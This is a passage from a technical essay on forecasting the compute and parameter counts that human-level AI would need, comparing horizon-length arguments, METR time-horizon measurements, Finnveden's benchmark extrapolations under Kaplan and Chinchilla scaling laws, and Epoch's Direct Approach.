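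They also compared MNIST at the shortest horizon with a one-on-one version of Dota 2. For compute-efficient training, a model of a given size had to train for about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2, while the optimal model size grew with compute at a similar rate for both. Earlier work had found a factor of only about 20 between small images and text. The MNIST and Dota 2 results fit the idea that a longer horizon raises the amount of data needed without changing the form of the scaling law. However, nobody measured the horizon of Dota 2, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

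The digit experiment leaves out much of what makes long tasks difficult. Because the images were independent, the model's answers never affected what came next. The model also did not have to explore to find rewards. Hilton and colleagues did not study curricula, which lead a model from easy versions of a task to hard ones. They undertrained some of their larger models at the longer horizons, and they warned against relying on the exact values of their exponents.

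Finnveden's inference has a further problem, because the task at every horizon was to recognise the same ten digits. A network large enough to do this when its answers are rewarded immediately is also large enough when the reward is delayed. The experiment is decent evidence about data, but it could not show whether longer tasks need more parameters. However, Hilton and colleagues found that the affine function varied with model size, so the size that needs the least compute might shift with the horizon even in this simple case.

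### Why the horizon is hard to measure

Even if data requirements do grow with the horizon, a forecaster still has to estimate the horizon's length. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos, a researcher at the AI forecasting institute Epoch, reached what he called a weak conclusion, that the hypothesis could not in practice be used to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. In principle, the feedback loop for running a company could be up to eight orders of magnitude longer than the one for balancing a pole on one's hand.

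One could measure the horizon by training models of many sizes on a task and fitting a scaling law. Villalobos noted that even world-class teams had probably got the exponents in such laws wrong, and thought only a handful of organisations could measure the horizon accurately. Those organisations could do so only for existing training methods.

An easier way to estimate horizon length is to consider how long a task's feedback loops are, but this probably gives too high a figure. A person learning to run a company, for example, gets most of the useful feedback in much less time than months or years, from meetings that go badly or products that arrive late. Nobody knows how to divide such a task into shorter parts or how much weight to give each one.

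The estimate also depends on the training method. A developer who uses a curriculum, or transfers skills from another task, can do most of the training on short tasks and use only a little long-horizon data. Villalobos suggested estimating the compute for each phase of training separately. Developers already train language models in phases, beginning with next-token prediction, which has a horizon of one token, and continuing with reinforcement learning, which arguably has a longer one. He leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had often managed to turn long problems into short ones.

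### Longer tasks since 2025

The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, has since measured the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They timed skilled people on most of them and estimated the rest. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

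probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The model therefore has a 50% chance of completing tasks of length h, which is its 50% time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). It doubled about every seven months. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter.

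A task time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a trained model can do, in units of human working time, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length measures how much experience is needed in training to determine whether a change to the model improves or worsens its performance. Comparing the two shows whether a model needs week-long feedback to learn week-long tasks.

METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many short ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only given what one has already tried. This requires some learning within the task, a modest version of the ability that Cotra expected to require long-horizon meta-learning.

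By early 2026 the tests were almost too easy to measure the models' horizons. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had predicted that the best models would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she guessed they would reach over 100 hours.

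*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

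These numbers are rough. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But errors of this size barely affect the increase from two seconds to a 40-hour week, which is a factor of about 70,000.

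### What the longer tasks imply about data

Developers got these results by training models to predict text and then using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits with the gains in coding and mathematics. They did not give models a working week of experience for every sample. If that had been necessary, even a model the size of GPT-3 would have required 1.7×10^12 samples of 40 hours each under Cotra's formula, or nearly eight billion years of experience, compared with 3,000 years for GPT-3.

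Reinforcement learning has a longer horizon than text prediction because the reward may come only after a long series of actions, but it need not raise the average horizon much. If 1% of the data had a horizon of an hour and the rest one second, the average would be 37 seconds, close to the median of Cotra's short category. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. This suggests that text prediction still accounted for most of the compute at that time.

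For tasks of up to a week, this is strong evidence against setting the effective horizon equal to the length of the task. It supports the view that predicting text teaches most of what a model needs, and favours training requirements near the bottom of Cotra's range. For a model with 3×10^14 parameters, that means closer to 10^31 FLOP than to 10^38. At least for software, the methods she expected to mature in the 2030s or later have worked sooner.

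The evidence is weaker for work that is hard to check. In METR's updated tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's analysis *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections of METR's horizons with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Long horizons could still matter for this kind of work, where nobody can quickly tell a good decision from a bad one.

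There may also be few tasks with a horizon of a year. Cotra argued in March that long projects are usually collections of shorter tasks, and that few tasks are "intrinsically" year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture might be an exception. If she is right, AI agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might complete projects of any size by dividing them up. She thought this probably would not work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months.

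### What remains untested about parameters

These results are much weaker evidence about whether long tasks need more parameters than short ones. If a model completes week-long software tasks half the time, its parameter count is an upper limit on the number needed to do so. But a much smaller model might have been enough for short tasks, in which case a curve based on short tasks would underestimate the parameters needed for long ones.

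Longer tasks may require much larger models because errors accumulate. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. To have the same chance of completing ten times as many, it needs an error rate of about 0.1%, a difference that a benchmark of short questions can hardly detect. If error rates fell with model size only as fast as the parameter term in the Chinchilla law, this tenfold reduction would take nearly 900 times as many parameters.

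That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because models can notice and correct their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failed attempts, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later model. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and always failed at about another third. Independent mistakes would produce more mixed results, so many of the failures probably occurred because the model lacked particular abilities. Either more parameters or better training might supply those abilities.

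METR's trend cannot separate these explanations because it compares models by release date, and newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size. A direct test would be to train models of several sizes in the same way and find the smallest one that reaches a given success rate at each task length. If the smallest model needed were about the same size for one-minute tasks as for week-long ones, it would be reasonable to use benchmark curves in place of curves based on long tasks.

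## From benchmark curves to a parameter count

Finnveden put published benchmark scores on a common scale, plotted them against each model's loss and extended the curves towards a perfect score. He then used a scaling law to find how many parameters a model would need to reach the loss at that point. Replacing that scaling law lowers the parameter count by a factor of 30 to 100.

### Scores on a common scale

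The scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, for which OpenAI trained eight models with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so the upper end of every curve depends heavily on a single model.

Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into the paper's 11 categories. Most test language and general knowledge, with tasks such as translating a sentence, answering a trivia question, choosing the word that ends a passage or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Others test arithmetic and unscrambling the letters of a word. One category, ANLI, consists of questions that people wrote to fool language models, in three rounds with a newly trained model each time.

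A score of 60% means different things on a test with two possible answers and on a test with thousands. Finnveden therefore rescaled every score:

normalised score = (score − chance) ÷ (maximum − chance)

Chance is the score a model would get by answering at random or by always giving the most common answer. The maximum is Finnveden's assumption. Where a human score was available, he set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation, he guessed a maximum of 55 on the BLEU scale, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a human. On a test with four options per question and a maximum of 95%, a model that gets 60% of the answers right has a normalised score of (60 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 50%.

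On this scale, most categories began and ended at similar levels, improved at similar rates and followed roughly straight lines. Finnveden pointed out that this is partly because researchers choose tests that are about the right difficulty for current models. The similarity still made it reasonable to extrapolate the average of the 11 categories.

Arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI did not fit the pattern. On arithmetic and unscrambling, the small models made no progress, and then scores rose sharply for larger models. Finnveden thought these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick. Part of the trick may be learning which letters or digits each token contains, since the models read text in chunks. On ANLI, only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to improve.

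### Why he plotted scores against loss

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* explains why extending OpenAI's published graph of benchmark scores against model size would give the wrong answer. OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. The data-constrained law of Kaplan and colleagues, L(N, D), gives 310 billion tokens as the compute-efficient amount for GPT-3, so 300 billion was about right for that model. For the smallest model the law gives 1.5 billion, so that model received 200 times the compute-efficient amount.

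The extra text made the small models unusually good for their size, so the line from small to large models is too shallow. Kaplan's formula predicts a loss of 2.72 for the smallest model with 300 billion tokens, compared with 2.87 with 1.5 billion. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the smallest and largest models as OpenAI trained them reaches a loss of 1.06, a target used below, at 1.4×10^14 parameters. If the amount of text instead grows with model size at the formula's recommended rate, 6.6×10^13 parameters are enough, so plotting against size would have roughly doubled the estimate.

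A second problem with size is that, by the same formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens could not get its loss below 1.52, and GPT-3's predicted loss was already 1.66. Ever larger models trained on the same text would therefore stop improving fairly soon, but that is weak evidence about models whose developers also collect more text.

Loss avoids both problems because it reflects size and data together. Finnveden put each model's loss on GPT-3's validation text, which is held back from training, on a logarithmic axis. In Kaplan's laws, loss is a power law in parameters, data and compute, so each step along this axis corresponds to multiplying each of the three by a fixed factor. This let him relabel the axis in parameters, tokens or FLOP.

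### Straight lines and sigmoids

To extend the curves, Finnveden fitted two shapes. One was a straight line. The other was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts at 0%, rises fastest at 50% and levels off towards 100%:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x measures progress along the logarithmic axis, m is the point where the score is 50%, and k sets the steepness. Near the top of the curve, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Errors there follow a power law in compute, much as loss does, which is a reason to expect something like a sigmoid.

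Noisy scores from below the bend give very little information about where the bend will come, so Finnveden had to rely on judgement. He expected straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%, because progress would probably slow before then. He preferred sigmoids as a median guess but thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, since the scores still looked straight and might stay that way until 80% or 90%. He kept arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI in the average, but left all three out of the separate straight-line projections and ANLI out of the separate sigmoids.

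### Choosing between two of Kaplan's laws

Each curve gives the loss at which a score approaches its maximum. Kaplan and colleagues proposed two laws for converting a loss into a model size, but the two give different results for very large models.

The compute-optimal law assumes unlimited text and gives the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of compute. The data-constrained law, L(N, D), gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens until it stops improving, however many passes that takes. Training requires at least one pass over the data, so the minimum compute for a given loss is the smallest value of 6 × N × D among the combinations of N and D that reach that loss.

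Past the crossing point at around 10^12 parameters, the compute-optimal law predicts results from less than one full pass through the training text. This is probably because larger models learn more from each token and need fewer passes, a trend the law extends indefinitely. No model can finish in less than one pass, so Finnveden switched to the data-constrained law beyond the crossing point. He acknowledged that something unpredictable could happen where the two laws diverge.

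The choice of scaling law changes the parameter count much more than the compute. At 10^28 FLOP, the data-constrained law predicts a loss of 1.06 for a model with 6.6×10^13 parameters. With the published constants, the compute-optimal law predicts the same loss at about 9×10^27 FLOP, but with about 9×10^14 parameters and only 3×10^12 tokens. Under the data-constrained law, no model of any size could get below a loss of about 1.2 with that few tokens. If Finnveden had used the compute-optimal law, his parameter count would have been 14 times larger.

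Finnveden had good reason not to, since one pass is a real minimum, but he may still have underestimated compute. GPT-3 used about six times the minimum compute that the data-constrained law gives for the loss it reached, and he took this factor as a rough limit on his possible error. If the gap exists because models need extra passes, the compute rises but the parameter count does not. The constants are also uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues published a second set, fitted slightly differently, which made Finnveden's compute estimates two to five times larger. For a loss of 1.06, that set gives 3.7×10^28 FLOP and 9×10^13 parameters, only about a third more parameters than the first set gives.

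The loss of 1.06 is hard to believe. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that their laws cross, at a loss of about 1.7, because models have by then extracted all the reliable information in text. If that is roughly right, no model will reach 1.06. Finnveden anticipated this problem and argued that if the loss levels off, benchmark scores will probably keep improving with compute much as before, because the steady relation is between the reducible part of the loss and the reducible part of the errors. This is plausible, but it means that the far end of his loss axis really measures compute, and the loss values marked there are unrealistic.

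### The results in 2020

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought a 100-fold increase would probably not be enough, but that an increase of 100,000 to 1 million times, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, more likely than not would be. Better software might cut that cost by about a factor of ten, even after allowing for bottlenecks such as a shortage of text, and cheaper hardware could cut it by another factor of ten within five to ten years.

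Starting from GPT-3's 3.15×10^23 FLOP, his law turns the increases into these sizes:

| Compute beyond GPT-3 | Training compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 3×10^26 FLOP | 9×10^12 | 6×10^12 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3×10^28 FLOP | 1.3×10^14 | 4×10^13 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 3×10^29 FLOP | 4.8×10^14 | 1.1×10^14 |

Cotra's median of 3×10^14 parameters falls between the last two rows, at about 5.6 orders of magnitude. Under Finnveden's law, the estimates therefore did agree, but only loosely, because his range of three to six orders of magnitude covers a factor of more than 50 in parameters.

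The eight models span a factor of 1,400 in size, and the last two rows extrapolate about as far again, to models 700 to 2,800 times the size of GPT-3. The token counts also far exceeded the available data. Finnveden estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held slightly more than 10^12 tokens. He saw ways to get at least ten times as much from sources such as books and private documents, and would not have been shocked if poorer sources made training up to ten times more expensive.

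If one accepts Cotra's framework, he wrote, "I'm inclined to treat these extrapolations as a guess" about how many parameters human equivalence would require. A near-perfect score on these tests might not amount to human-level ability, and he did not expect a model that achieved one to transform the economy.

### The same scores under the Chinchilla law

By 2022 Kaplan's laws were out of date. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM to his graph and called the reliance on those laws "pretty shaky". Readers asked how the Chinchilla law would change the forecast. One overlaid the published curves and estimated that 10^25 FLOP might now achieve what had taken 10^27. Finnveden replied that this estimate ignored the crossover, which his extrapolation had allowed for.

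He also noticed that the two teams' losses were not comparable, which ruled out simply moving the curves across.

Finnveden's *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2023) gets round this by converting through model size and data. For each GPT-3 model, he took the loss that OpenAI had reported, calculated the smallest numbers of parameters and tokens needed to reach it under Kaplan's law, and put those numbers into the Chinchilla formula to get a reducible loss. Using the models' actual sizes and their 300 billion tokens would probably have overstated the performance of the small models, whose training settings were unlikely to make full use of so much text. The two methods differ in equivalent compute by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3.

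The average sigmoid for the GPT-3 models and PaLM reached 90% at about 10^28 FLOP on the old axis and at about 5×10^26 FLOP on the new one, a twentieth of the compute, even though the scores were the same. The conversion had moved the small models to the right and PaLM to the left, so the same rise in scores took place over a shorter distance and the curve became steeper.

To compare these results with Cotra's median, we need to convert both into parameters. Under Kaplan's data-constrained law, making 6 × N × D as small as possible for a given loss links the tokens to the parameters:

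D = 2.44×10^13 × (N ÷ 6.4×10^13)^0.738

Multiplying by 6N gives the compute:

C = 9.37×10^27 × (N ÷ 6.4×10^13)^1.738

Setting C to 10^28 gives N = 6.6×10^13 parameters and D = 2.5×10^13 tokens. As a check, 6 × 6.6×10^13 × 2.5×10^13 is 9.9×10^27, which matches C to within rounding.

The simplest method for Chinchilla is the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, so D is 20N and compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Setting this equal to 5×10^26 gives N = √(4.17×10^24), which is 2.0×10^12 parameters.

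The other method is to use the fitted loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published. Its compute-optimal size is:

N = 1.345 × (C ÷ 6)^0.4516

At 5×10^26 FLOP this gives 6.8×10^11 parameters and 1.2×10^14 tokens, or 178 tokens per parameter. The table adds the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues:

| Law | Compute at 90% | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Cotra's median is larger by |
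|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, data-constrained | 10^28 FLOP | 6.6×10^13 | 0.4 | 4.5 times |
| Chinchilla, rule of thumb | 5×10^26 FLOP | 2.0×10^12 | 20 | 150 times |
| Chinchilla, formula as published | 5×10^26 FLOP | 6.8×10^11 | 178 | 440 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 5×10^26 FLOP | 2.3×10^12 | 16 | 130 times |

The new parameter count is lower for two reasons. First, training takes less compute. Under Kaplan's relation between compute and size, a budget of 5×10^26 FLOP would have meant 1.2×10^13 parameters, about 5.6 times fewer than before. Second, under the Chinchilla law, a larger share of any compute budget goes to data, which lowers the count by a further factor of 6 under the rule of thumb or 17 under the published formula.

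I would put more weight on 2×10^12 than on 7×10^11.

Finnveden used the published formula to place the models on his new axis, so it is the more consistent choice. But Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that its rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and Hoffmann's two other methods of estimating the best size also support a ratio of about 20. The corrected row is only approximate, because a different formula would also have moved the models on Finnveden's axis and changed the 5×10^26 figure.

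No formula would make the parameter count very precise, because loss changes little with model size when compute is fixed. Under the published formula, a model with 2.0×10^12 parameters has a reducible loss only 6% higher than one with 6.8×10^11, and about 40% more compute would make up the difference. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found that models from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute. A benchmark curve can therefore give a fairly precise estimate of compute but leave the parameter count uncertain by a factor of three.

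That uncertainty is small compared with the new gap between the two forecasts. Under Kaplan's law, the 90% point was within a factor of five of Cotra's median. Under Chinchilla's law, it is more than a hundred times lower than her median, though still just inside her 80% interval, which starts at 3×10^11 parameters.

The gap in training compute has grown under the new law. Finnveden explained in 2022 that benchmark milestones should arrive sooner, because the same compute now yields more performance, while Cotra's model should forecast a later date, because it takes a fixed parameter count from the brain and each parameter now requires more data. When he put the new data requirements into his copy of her model, the median training compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. For a model of exactly 3×10^14 parameters, Finnveden's original law gives 1.4×10^29 FLOP, 14 times the compute at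 his 90% point. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same model requires 1.1×10^31 FLOP, more than 20,000 times the revised figure for that point.

### Other choices that move the result

In the 2022 update, Finnveden called the weighting of the benchmarks "totally arbitrary", described his assumed maximum scores as hunches and said that sigmoids had never been especially well motivated.

The shape of the curve matters most near the top. Suppose, for illustration, that the average score is 50% at GPT-3's compute and that a sigmoid takes it to 90% after 4.5 orders of magnitude, the distance from GPT-3 to 10^28 FLOP. The same sigmoid reaches 95% after 6.0 orders of magnitude and 99% after 9.4. "Near-optimal" could mean either 90% or 99%, but under Kaplan's law, 99% would take nearly 700 times as many parameters. A straight line with the same initial slope reaches 90% after only 3.3 orders of magnitude,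 with a fifth of the parameters the sigmoid needs for that score.

A sigmoid is also symmetrical, so the fit assumes that scores will approach the maximum in the same way that they rose from chance, which is not guaranteed. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) offers some support for the general shape. It covers 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute, and finds that overall performance on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of tests, rises fairly smoothly and is consistent with an S-curve. Many different S-curves fit that description, and they can differ widely over the last 10% of the score range.

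The assumed maximum can determine whether a curve reaches 90% at all. On a four-option test where Finnveden would set the maximum at 95%, mistakes and ambiguities in the answer key might limit even a perfect reader to 85%. The highest possible normalised score would then be (85 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 86%, and no model would ever reach 90%. For translation, where the maximum of 55 was a guess, a model with a BLEU score of 40 is at 73%. If the true maximum were 45, the same model would be at 89%, almost at 90%.

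The weights matter because a few unusual tests can distort the average. OpenAI's own graph averaged 42 benchmarks, and the paper warned against treating the result as rigorous or meaningful. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 for a typical category, so its sudden improvement made the whole average accelerate at the end. Finnveden's equal weighting of categories removed most of that effect, but it gave a single test of SAT analogies as much weight as all eight benchmarks of SuperGLUE, a standard suite. Under equal weights, one low-scoring category can also pull down the average. If ten categories were at 98% and ANLI at 10%, the average would be 90%.

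The remaining assumption is that loss is a good stand-in for ability. Finnveden's method treats a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less as equally capable if they predict text equally well. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar for other kinds of text. A model's loss on books or Wikipedia depended almost entirely on its loss on the training distribution, and hardly at all on how long it had trained. But predicting Wikipedia text resembles the training task more closely than answering questions does, and they warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

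The eight GPT-3 models cannot be used to test the assumption that models with equal loss perform equally well whatever their size, because each size was trained on only one amount of data. Few-shot scores improved faster with size than zero-shot scores did. Size itself may make models better at learning from examples in the prompt, but the larger models' lower loss could equally explain the difference. If size itself does help, the Chinchilla conversion underestimates the parameter count, since it replaces a huge model trained on 0.4 tokens per parameter with a much smaller one trained on 20 or more.

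The best evidence against a large advantage of that kind comes from comparing Chinchilla with Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but predicted text better, and it did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, with two ties, and on all but four of 62 BIG-Bench tasks. Lower loss outweighed smaller size on nearly all of these tests. However, the two models differ in size by only a factor of four, while the change of scaling law moved Finnveden's parameter count by a factor of at least 30.

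## Where the human level is set

A scaling curve converts a performance target into a parameter count, so the forecaster must first define human-level performance. Finnveden's target was a near-perfect score on a set of benchmarks. A 2019 projection used a target error rate, and a 2023 projection used text that an expert judge cannot tell from a person's. The resulting parameter counts differ by much more than the factor of 30 to 100 that came from changing the scaling law.

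### A target error rate

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) projected how much data and how many parameters five kinds of AI system would need to reach "frontier" accuracy. Its targets came from experts and from earlier estimates of the lowest possible error. Image classifiers, for example, had to cut the share of images they got wrong from 19.4% to 5%. The target for language models was a loss close to the estimated lower bound on the entropy of English (the irreducible loss).

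The best word-predicting models of the time had a loss of 3.37 nats per word (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and the target was 2.48. Reaching the target would lower perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, from 29 to 12. A model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words.

Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu used two fitted formulas, where m is the number of words in the training set:

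loss = 13.0 × m^−0.066

parameters ∝ m^0.68

Reaching the target means multiplying the loss by 2.48 ÷ 3.37, or 0.736. The data must therefore grow by a factor of (3.37 ÷ 2.48)^(1/0.066), which is about 100, and the parameters by 100^0.68, or 23. Starting from a model with about a billion parameters and 768 million words, this gives 23.8 billion parameters and 77 billion words.

Because the loss falls so slowly with data, a small change in the first exponent has a large effect:

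| Exponent | Growth in data | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.050 | 460 times | 67 billion |
| −0.060 | 166 times | 33 billion |
| −0.066 (as fitted) | 104 times | 24 billion |
| −0.080 | 46 times | 14 billion |
| −0.103 | 20 times | 8 billion |

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the last exponent to dataset size a year later, for a newer type of network. The answer is also sensitive to the target. Lowering it by 7%, from 2.48 to 2.3 nats, would more than double the parameters needed.

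For models that predict one character at a time, the target was 0.70 bits per character, down from 1.30, and the projected size was 146 billion parameters. Even rounding the exponent changes the projected data requirement. The paper gives an exponent of −0.092, which would require 836 times as much data, but its figure of 971 times corresponds to −0.090.

The word and character targets set roughly the same standard of prediction. A loss of 2.48 nats per word is 3.6 bits, or about 0.70 bits per character if words averaged five characters. English words, counting the space, are slightly longer than that. Most of the sixfold difference between 24 billion and 146 billion parameters therefore comes from the fitted curves and the models they are based on.

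A more basic problem is that neither formula has an irreducible term. Hestness and colleagues expected real learning curves to flatten out eventually, but they extended the power law to a target they chose because it was close to the floor. If 2.48 nats is the entropy of English, no model of any size will reach it.

GPT-3 was seven times the projected size for word models, but its loss was still well above the target. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) cites a word-level perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. That is a loss of 3.02 nats, which the 2019 curve would have predicted at about 3 billion parameters. This suggests that the projection was too optimistic about loss, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different text and GPT-3 had no special training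 for the Penn Treebank.

The target of 2.48 nats also probably has little to do with human ability. A 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12, which happens to match the target. Shlegeris and colleagues traced that figure to a 2017 study in which people rated how human sentences seemed. Its researchers fitted a cubic curve to the ratings of language models, the best of which was small and weak by later standards, and extrapolated a long way to find the perplexity of a "human" model. Shlegeris and colleagues do not accept the result.

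### Text that a judge cannot tell from a person's

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used a method that Epoch calls the Direct Approach instead of choosing a loss by intuition. It assumes that if an expert cannot distinguish a model's work from a competent person's, the model must be at least as competent as that person. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example that an AI can program if nobody can tell whether a code repository was produced by the AI or by an expert programmer.

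The link to scaling laws comes from splitting the loss into two parts:

loss = entropy of human text + divergence between the model and human text

The divergence is the reducible loss. It is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model each were to write that token. If the reducible loss is 0.01 nats, 100 tokens provide about one nat of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7.

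Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence in either direction. This takes odds of nine to one, or 2.2 nats. Since the judge will stop at the wrong answer a tenth of the time, the average evidence in the right direction is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge learns from the text more slowly by a constant "slowdown" factor. The average number of tokens the human judge needs, called k, is then:

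k = 1.76 × slowdown ÷ reducible loss

The paper illustrates k with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, since very few games last that long.

GPT-3's reducible loss under the Chinchilla law is about 0.31 nats, so an ideal judge would need about six tokens to recognise its writing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53 for human judges, so a person would need about 300 tokens, or 225 words.

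For transformative AI, Epoch's researchers chose the task of writing a scientific paper. Their 80% interval for the necessary k ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. Using that midpoint and the median slowdown, we can work out a parameter count:

1. The reducible loss has to be 1.76 × 53 ÷ 21,000, or 0.0044 nats per token. This is about a seventieth of GPT-3's.
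2. At the compute-optimal split, the parameter term of the Chinchilla law makes up 45% of the reducible loss, so 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 = 0.45 × 0.0044.
3. Solving for N gives about 4×10^15 parameters. The matching dataset is about 5×10^18 tokens and the training compute about 10^35 FLOP.

(Epoch lists the constant 406.4 as 306, which would cut the parameter count to 1.8×10^15.)

The result is about 14 times Cotra's median, but it is very sensitive to its inputs, because the parameter count grows almost as the cube of k. Requiring indistinguishability over 5,600 tokens, Epoch's estimate of the average length of a scientific paper, instead of 21,000 lowers the count to 8×10^13, a quarter of Cotra's median. The two ends of Epoch's interval for k give 4×10^12 and 4×10^18 parameters. A slowdown of 290, which Epoch placed at the 85th percentile, gives 3×10^13, and a slowdown of 10 gives nearly 6×10^17.

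Nobody had measured the slowdown, but Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to do so, in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Epoch AI called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input of all. The values for both the slowdown and k came from an internal poll.

The parameter count depends less on the exact scaling law than the training compute does. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, reaching the same reducible loss takes 2×10^15 parameters, about half as many as with the original constants, and 1/400 of the training compute. The correction mostly changed the data term, so it mainly affects the number of tokens.

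However, both calculations assume that the irreducible loss in the formula is the true entropy of human text. The original and corrected fits give values for it that differ by 0.13 nats, nearly 30 times the gap of 0.0044 that the method is meant to measure. If a model's loss levels off even slightly above the true entropy, a patient judge will always be able to tell its text from a human's, however large the model is. Epoch also acknowledged that the Chinchilla law comes from models of internet text, which may scale differently from models of scientific papers.

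Even with the right inputs, the Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the training needed, because another way of automating research might need far less. To fool an expert for 21,000 tokens, a model has to match human habits of phrasing and punctuation that don't affect the quality of the science. Similarly, a program can play Go better than any person and still be easy to recognise by its style of play. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that he did not expect developers to build transformative AI by copying human behaviour exactly.

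Epoch thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of this kind remained dominant. To turn the bound into a central estimate, its researchers moved the whole distribution closer to 10^25 FLOP, cutting each value's distance from that point to five sevenths on a logarithmic scale. This lowers the 10^35 FLOP above to 1.5×10^32, for which the original Chinchilla formula gives an optimal size of 2×10^14 parameters. The result is very close to Cotra's median but is poor support for it, because the researchers chose five sevenths by judgement and a different fraction would have given a different answer.

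Epoch's default settings, combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. But Barnett called the method very speculative when he introduced it, and thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting.

### Near-perfect benchmark scores

An advantage of Finnveden's target is that researchers already measure it. He set the maximum of his normalised scale about 5% above the human score, so human performance falls a little below the top. If people get 90% on a four-option test and the maximum is 95%, the human level is (90 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 93%. On a two-option test with a human score of 80%, it is (80 − 50) ÷ (85 − 50), or 86%. On the illustrative sigmoid used earlier, going from 86% to 93% takes about 1.6 more orders of magnitude, or eight times as many parameters under Kaplan's law.

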